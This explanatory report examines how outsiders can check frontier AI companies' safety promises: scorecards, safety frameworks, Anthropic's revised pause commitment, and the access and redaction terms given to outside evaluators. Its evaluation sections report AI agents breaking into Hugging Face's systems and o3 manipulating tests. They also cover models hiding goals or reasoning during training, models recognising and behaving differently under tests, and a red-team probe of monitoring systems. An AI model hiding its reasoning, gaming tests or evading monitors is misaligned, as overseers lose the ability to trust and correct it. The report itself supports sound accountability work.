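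The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. CNA reports that they also agreed to announce, by the same deadline, a process for introducing the internal controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, when the minimum standards for the controls are also due.

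The new dates make parts of the Accord easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor by 1 January. The minimum standards are harder to assess, because the companies write them and nobody has said how strict they must be.

### Three public scorecards

Several organisations grade AI companies regularly, so their results are more recent than the study of the 2023 promises. But these grades cover general safety practice or transparency and do not directly measure whether a company kept a particular promise.

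The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its staff collect public documents and test results, and survey companies on matters outsiders can't easily see, such as protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six areas. Each expert decides how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averages their grades.

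The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators. Selected grades appear below.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
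| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The industry's weakest area was "existential safety," which refers to plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for all of humanity.

Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel largely agreed or whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for each of their 480 scores.

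The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by academic researchers, measures disclosure, not safety. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's properties, and how people use it. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

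SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk against practices from other dangerous industries. It looks at how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. In its 2025 assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks, scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

A company's result depends heavily on the standard used. Anthropic, for example, scored 80 per cent on the 2023 promises, while SaferAI gave it 35 per cent and the Future of Life Institute gave it a C+. These results are compatible because many of the 2023 indicators required only some documented activity, while SaferAI looks for precise risk limits of the kind a nuclear operator might set.

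### What the scores measure

All of these scorecards depend heavily on what companies disclose. A low score may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published nothing about it. IBM, for example, scored zero for insider threats, but it may well protect its own models with the tools it sells to customers.

Companies sometimes have a good reason to withhold information, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible. For example, a company can say that it has an insider threat programme without explaining how to evade it.

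How much can be inferred from a lack of public evidence also depends on the promise. Rewards for reporting flaws only work if outsiders know about them, so a company with a working scheme would normally advertise it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, and the lack of public evidence suggests fairly strongly that they had no adequate scheme. The same lack of evidence is a much weaker sign that a company has no adequate insider threat detection.

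High scores have the opposite weakness, because a company can earn them by publishing documents. Google got the point for reporting its model's limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI described a number of safety problems in its system card but got no point, because the researchers did not consider the description comprehensive. It is hard to see why Google's short section deserved the better score.

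Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for constructive steps even when other parts of their business worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it had joined partnerships against sexual abuse material. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The AI Safety Index has the same bias towards disclosure, although its survey and test results reduce that bias. Each of the top three companies got its best score in information sharing, which accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The survey answers come from the companies, and the reviewers cannot inspect a company's systems to confirm its answers.

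Scorecards can still detect a missing document or a withdrawn pledge, and they give companies a reason to publish more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would count as keeping them. They also suggest that companies report within six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. For the Accord, such reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

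## What can outsiders check in a company's own safety framework?

An outsider can read a company's safety framework, compare it with earlier versions and see whether the company publishes the reports it promised. Outsiders have a much harder time checking the judgements the company makes when it applies the framework, such as whether a model has become dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough.

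Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models, chooses safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes some account of what it did.

### From threshold to publication

A capability threshold is an ability that would lead the company to treat a model as dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, for risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework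 to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

The companies write these definitions themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders can easily inspect the revised policy because Anthropic publishes each version with a list of changes. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

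The company then tests the model and interprets the results. All three frameworks mention outside testers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it works with third parties "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it could use no outside testers for a particular model and still comply with its policy.

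Outsiders can repeat some of the published tests on a released model. However, that model usually has safeguards that block dangerous answers, and outsiders can't tell which results the company left out or how hard its testers tried. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. It deserves credit for reporting the missing techniques, which outsiders could not easily have discovered.

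A dispute over Google's Deep Think reasoning mode shows how much a persistent outsider can check. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google's framework requires new tests after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The group could establish how much the score had risen and when Google published its documents, but it could not see the further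 tests.

If a model crosses a threshold, the company decides which safeguards it needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, which senior management can approve or reject. In April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Even a stricter requirement depends on who interprets it. In a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that also raised questions under California law, OpenAI defended its choice of safeguards by calling its framework ambiguous.

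Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse include programs that screen questions and answers, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways round them. Outsiders can test some of these safeguards by trying to trick the public model, but they cannot inspect the security around the model's weights. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, Anthropic changed its security standard by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

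Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress. In February 2026 it committed to developing an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early, based on Anthropic's own comparison.

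Executives decide whether to go ahead with a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" and then inform the board and the Trust. Anthropic needs the approval of these two bodies only if its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left comparable decisions to governance bodies inside Google. Outsiders can see whether these companies release a model, but they rarely learn who objected.

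Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and explaining why it believes the benefits justify them. It may remove passages for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It discloses each cut and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report. Before July 2026, Anthropic promised it to all staff with regular clearance. The policy also requires an outside review in some circumstances. Other readers can check whether a report arrived on time and whether its reasoning is coherent, but they can't know whether a missing passage would have changed their minds.

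### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic can change any of its rules, and in February 2026 it changed the most important one, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had restated that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause. If a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

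Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The most demanding measures are now recommendations, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. Its promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
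- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all the competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a rival whose safeguards are weak, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. A pause would arguably be most valuable in this situation, but it is certainly also where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which situation Anthropic was in, because that depends on competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information itself.

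Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) announced the change and gave the company's reasons. Test results had left Anthropic in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models existed by the time it ended. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards were also beyond any one company. A report by RAND, a research organisation, described the highest grade of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. The new policy itself also cited the problem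 of less careful rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. In remarks quoted by Gallagher, he said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his point is a good one, because a company that must stop work if it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find it. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

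That warning did not satisfy critics. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if the promise had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have written it that way. The commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Gallagher concluded that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin by listing decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including a delay to its Mythos model.

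The critics are right that the promise changed substantially. Anthropic's reasons are about whether the old promise was wise. A reader could accept all of them and still conclude that outsiders have lost a fixed rule to hold the company to.

Anthropic has continued to delay work voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model, but only its staff and anyone it lets in can see when training began or whether the company waited 14 days before using a model to improve others.

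### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

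OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

Outsiders could inspect the definition, the dates and OpenAI's explanation. To check the conclusion, they would need to know which systems Astra attacked, how often it failed and how much help it had. They would also need a version of the model without its safeguards.

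The evidence is firmer for a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rated Critical and released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has begun to release fixes. OpenAI also sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers of the Linux operating system. Mozilla and the Linux maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real, but a bug report does not show how much guidance the model needed, which is part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

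OpenAI's announcement is more believable than an assurance of safety would have been, because a Critical rating brings extra duties and may delay a product. But the rating has some value as advertising, since customers for a security tool want a powerful one.

The duties may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. There are sensible reasons to revise the rules for Critical models after encountering the first one. Outsiders will be able to compare the old and new texts, but OpenAI decides whether to loosen the requirements.

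### Anthropic's decision on automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The second condition requires the pace of progress to roughly double.

In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, with the combined effect of scaling up training by a factor of nine. Two such years would produce a factor of 81 (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice the work may not produce twice the progress.

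The pace must also be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI gave such help. If models have long improved by ten points a year and still do, but would now improve by only four without AI's help, then AI has more than doubled the pace. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, after rewording the threshold in April, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

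In September, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the card a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The uncertainty range was 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the data could not show whether the pace had doubled.

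Five days later, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

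As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. Anthropic's definition covers a doubling that it will "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold before any particular model does. The distinction matters because the policy's promises to delay and its requirement for outside review apply to models that cross the threshold. It also leaves the timing open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but found it "plausible" that the company had crossed the threshold by then.

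Outsiders could inspect the definition, the published conclusions and the scores of released models, but those scores could have misled them. Mowshowitz writes that on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The argument fails when the unreleased models are included. METR saw their scores and much else, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

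The securities filing gave Anthropic a legal reason to be careful, since investors can sue over a seriously misleading statement in a share prospectus. But Anthropic based its decision partly on what it expects to happen, and outsiders can't check those expectations against the evidence it has released.

### The Trust and the committee

Each company has a body meant to oversee its executives. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. The Trust's main power is to elect some of the company's directors, and it appointed Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025.

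Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust also receives regular briefings. The board has to consult the Trust on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Trust can't veto them. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the Trust's advice, so outsiders may never learn whether the Trust opposed a change such as the new rule on pausing.

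OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and chooses its members from among the directors. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and can delay a model's release over safety concerns. It is hard for outsiders to tell when the committee has used that power. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards", but either the committee or executives could have made that decision.

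Much depends day to day on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, approves releases, interprets unclear wording and receives reports of violations. Staff can report to another executive instead, and any complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not assess whether the resulting decisions were sound.

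### The case for discretion

Some of this discretion is justified while the science of testing is immature. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy specified certain tests in advance. The company dropped this approach because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. For example, if Anthropic had set a pass mark on a biology quiz two years earlier, its current models would count as dangerous, although nobody has established how much their knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

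xAI did try a fixed number. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 per cent. With a number to compare, outsiders could spot the apparent breach at once, which they could not have done with a phrase such as "as appropriate". But they could not tell from the 49 per cent whether xAI had made its model more honest or had merely trained it to do better on the test.

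A company could make its choice of tests easier to examine and still remain free to choose them. Before testing a new model, it could publish which tests it plans to use and who will judge the results, then explain any departures from the plan afterwards. It could also publish objections from its own staff. Anthropic already collects internal criticism of each Risk Report and passes it to the board and the Trust, so it could release a version of that criticism with trade secrets removed.

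## What can outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

Outside evaluators can check more of a company's judgements if it shows them unreleased models, internal systems and confidential documents. Most have had only remote access to a finished or nearly finished model. Since March 2026, a few have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they can also question staff. They see far more than they may publish, because the companies can remove confidential evidence from the evaluators' reports, though some recent agreements let evaluators tell readers that evidence is missing and how much it mattered.

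### Which claims each kind of access supports

In the table, a reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model generates while working towards an answer. A training checkpoint is a version of the model that the company saved partway through training.

| Access | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product refused, or answered, particular dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards |
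| Pre-release version | The model had at least a certain level of ability before release | Whether customers get the same version |
| Reasoning traces | The model did or did not write down a plan to cheat, or a suspicion that it was in a test | Any reasoning that the model did not write down |
| Version without safeguards | Someone who defeated the safeguards would get at least this much help | How hard it is to defeat the safeguards |
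| Training checkpoints | A bad tendency appeared, grew or vanished during training | How the model behaves in real use |
| Internal systems | The company's monitoring catches certain kinds of misbehaviour by its own AI agents | Whether staff respond properly to the alerts |
| Documents | The company's argument follows from its own evidence | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
| Staff | Daily practice matches the written procedure | Anything staff do not know or will not discuss |

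Evaluators can test a released model without anyone's permission, but they rarely do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. Developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Tests of ability are more convincing when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave the model poor tools or too few attempts.

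Access to checkpoints matters because training can hide a problem as well as remove it. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on models that openly follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of this behaviour can increase during training and then disappear because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who sees only the final version might conclude that the problem never existed.

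### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 300 tasks and sees no attempts to get round its restrictions. The true rate of attempts could still be above zero, since a rare failure may not turn up in 300 tasks.

If the agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make 300 clean runs less likely, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/*n*.

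One per cent is a high rate for a company that uses agents heavily. If its agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, they could make 1,000 attempts a day to get round their restrictions, and the evaluator's result would still be unsurprising. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs. A company's own logs may contain that many, which is one reason to give evaluators access to internal records.

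The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that they represent the agent's real work. Three hundred small variations on one task are not independent, because an agent that handles the first one well will probably handle the rest well too. Making the tests representative is even harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested.

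Models that recognise tests make this worse. Live in the Future (2026), a technology blog, describes an Anthropic study that used a tool for turning a model's internal activity into words. The tool found signs that Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated on 26 per cent of coding benchmark problems and 16 per cent of safety tests about destructive code. In real conversations with users, the figure was below 1 per cent. Training can increase this awareness. Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training.

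A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. But suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 26 per cent of the 300 runs. Then only the other 222 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. If it recognises all 300, the evaluator learns nothing about real use, and another 30,000 runs of the same kind would not help. To correct the limit, the evaluator has to know which runs the model recognised. Reasoning traces can help, but in the Anthropic study the model did not state its suspicion, so the researchers needed access to its internal workings.

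Developers' own tests can fail too. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that strongly sought high scores in training. Anthropic's automated tests detected no severe problems in it, even though it readily joined in a simulated version of a real cyberattack.

### Short tests and document reviews

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, published in April 2025, was a limited test of the model's abilities. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for launch. But METR had relatively little time for testing, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and thought o3 might have scored higher if METR had put more work into drawing out its abilities. METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. It was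 free to publish these concerns, and added that testing before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

Later in 2025, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared existing internal materials, some unredacted, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. This kind of review can expose a weak argument, but reviewers who rely on a company's documents have limited means of discovering that the documents are wrong.

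METR has used such access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

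The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full reasoning traces, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

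This study could cover models that the public had never used, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. Its weakness was the approval stage, when a company could have blocked publication of a fact because it was embarrassing. Readers of the public report could not independently rule that out.

### The first evaluators inside the companies

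In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. They count two embedded assessments in AI before autumn 2026, both small.

The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, with substantial access to those systems and to staff who could answer questions. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and METR judged that none severely undermined Anthropic's main claims, according to a summary by 4o4 AI. METR published an account with sensitive details removed. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote testers would have struggled to find some of what METR found, because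 they would not have known how Anthropic's systems fitted together.

The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

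OpenAI removed confidential information from the resulting report. OpenAI's comments also led the evaluators to change its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that, apart from the confidential material, the report kept everything that mattered to their conclusions. They still endorsed those conclusions, and spoke well of the access they eventually got from OpenAI. They also admitted that some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices reflected a worry that a harsh result might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A company that grants access voluntarily can therefore influence a report without asking for any cuts, and readers can't tell where that has happened.

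### Who controls the report?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions include independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

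A month later, Reuters reported that the companies had privately been asking for much more control. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's position had begun to change in its talks with some evaluators.

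Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it would reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operated. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

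The companies' answers leave much of the Reuters account undisputed. Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial concerned approval of whole reports, which a company with a broad right to redact may not need. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but most technology contractors are not responsible for telling the public whether their client is safe.

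### Anthropic's arrangements of October 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

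Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights, because Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of a risk report on these terms.
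- Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- The third level adds employee-like access. METR was the only evaluator on it when Anthropic made the announcement.

Letting a new evaluator earn more freedom makes some sense, since an inexperienced team might misread a result or reveal something dangerous. But readers can learn little from a first-level evaluator's silence, because the evaluator may not have finished its work, or Anthropic may have refused to let it publish.

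METR later published two reports from work done under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's account of what its models might do against their developers' intentions. They relied entirely on the company's internal risk report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. METR disclosed both the right and the outcome.

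### A report with its best evidence removed

The other report was METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the report. METR's access included data on training and computing power and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

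Evaluators could still publish some valuable conclusions. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No outsider could have reached that judgement from the public version alone.

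Other conclusions are difficult to use without the evidence. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and found no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months. It said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in that conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. A legislator therefore has METR's tentative answer on whether progress will continue at this pace, but cannot ask another expert to check the reasoning. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

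Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said this study began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. The study is therefore an imperfect guide to what Anthropic will do now that METR has stronger rights. The first reports from the six embedded evaluators will be a better test, especially if they cover research methods that Anthropic considers commercially valuable.

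### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
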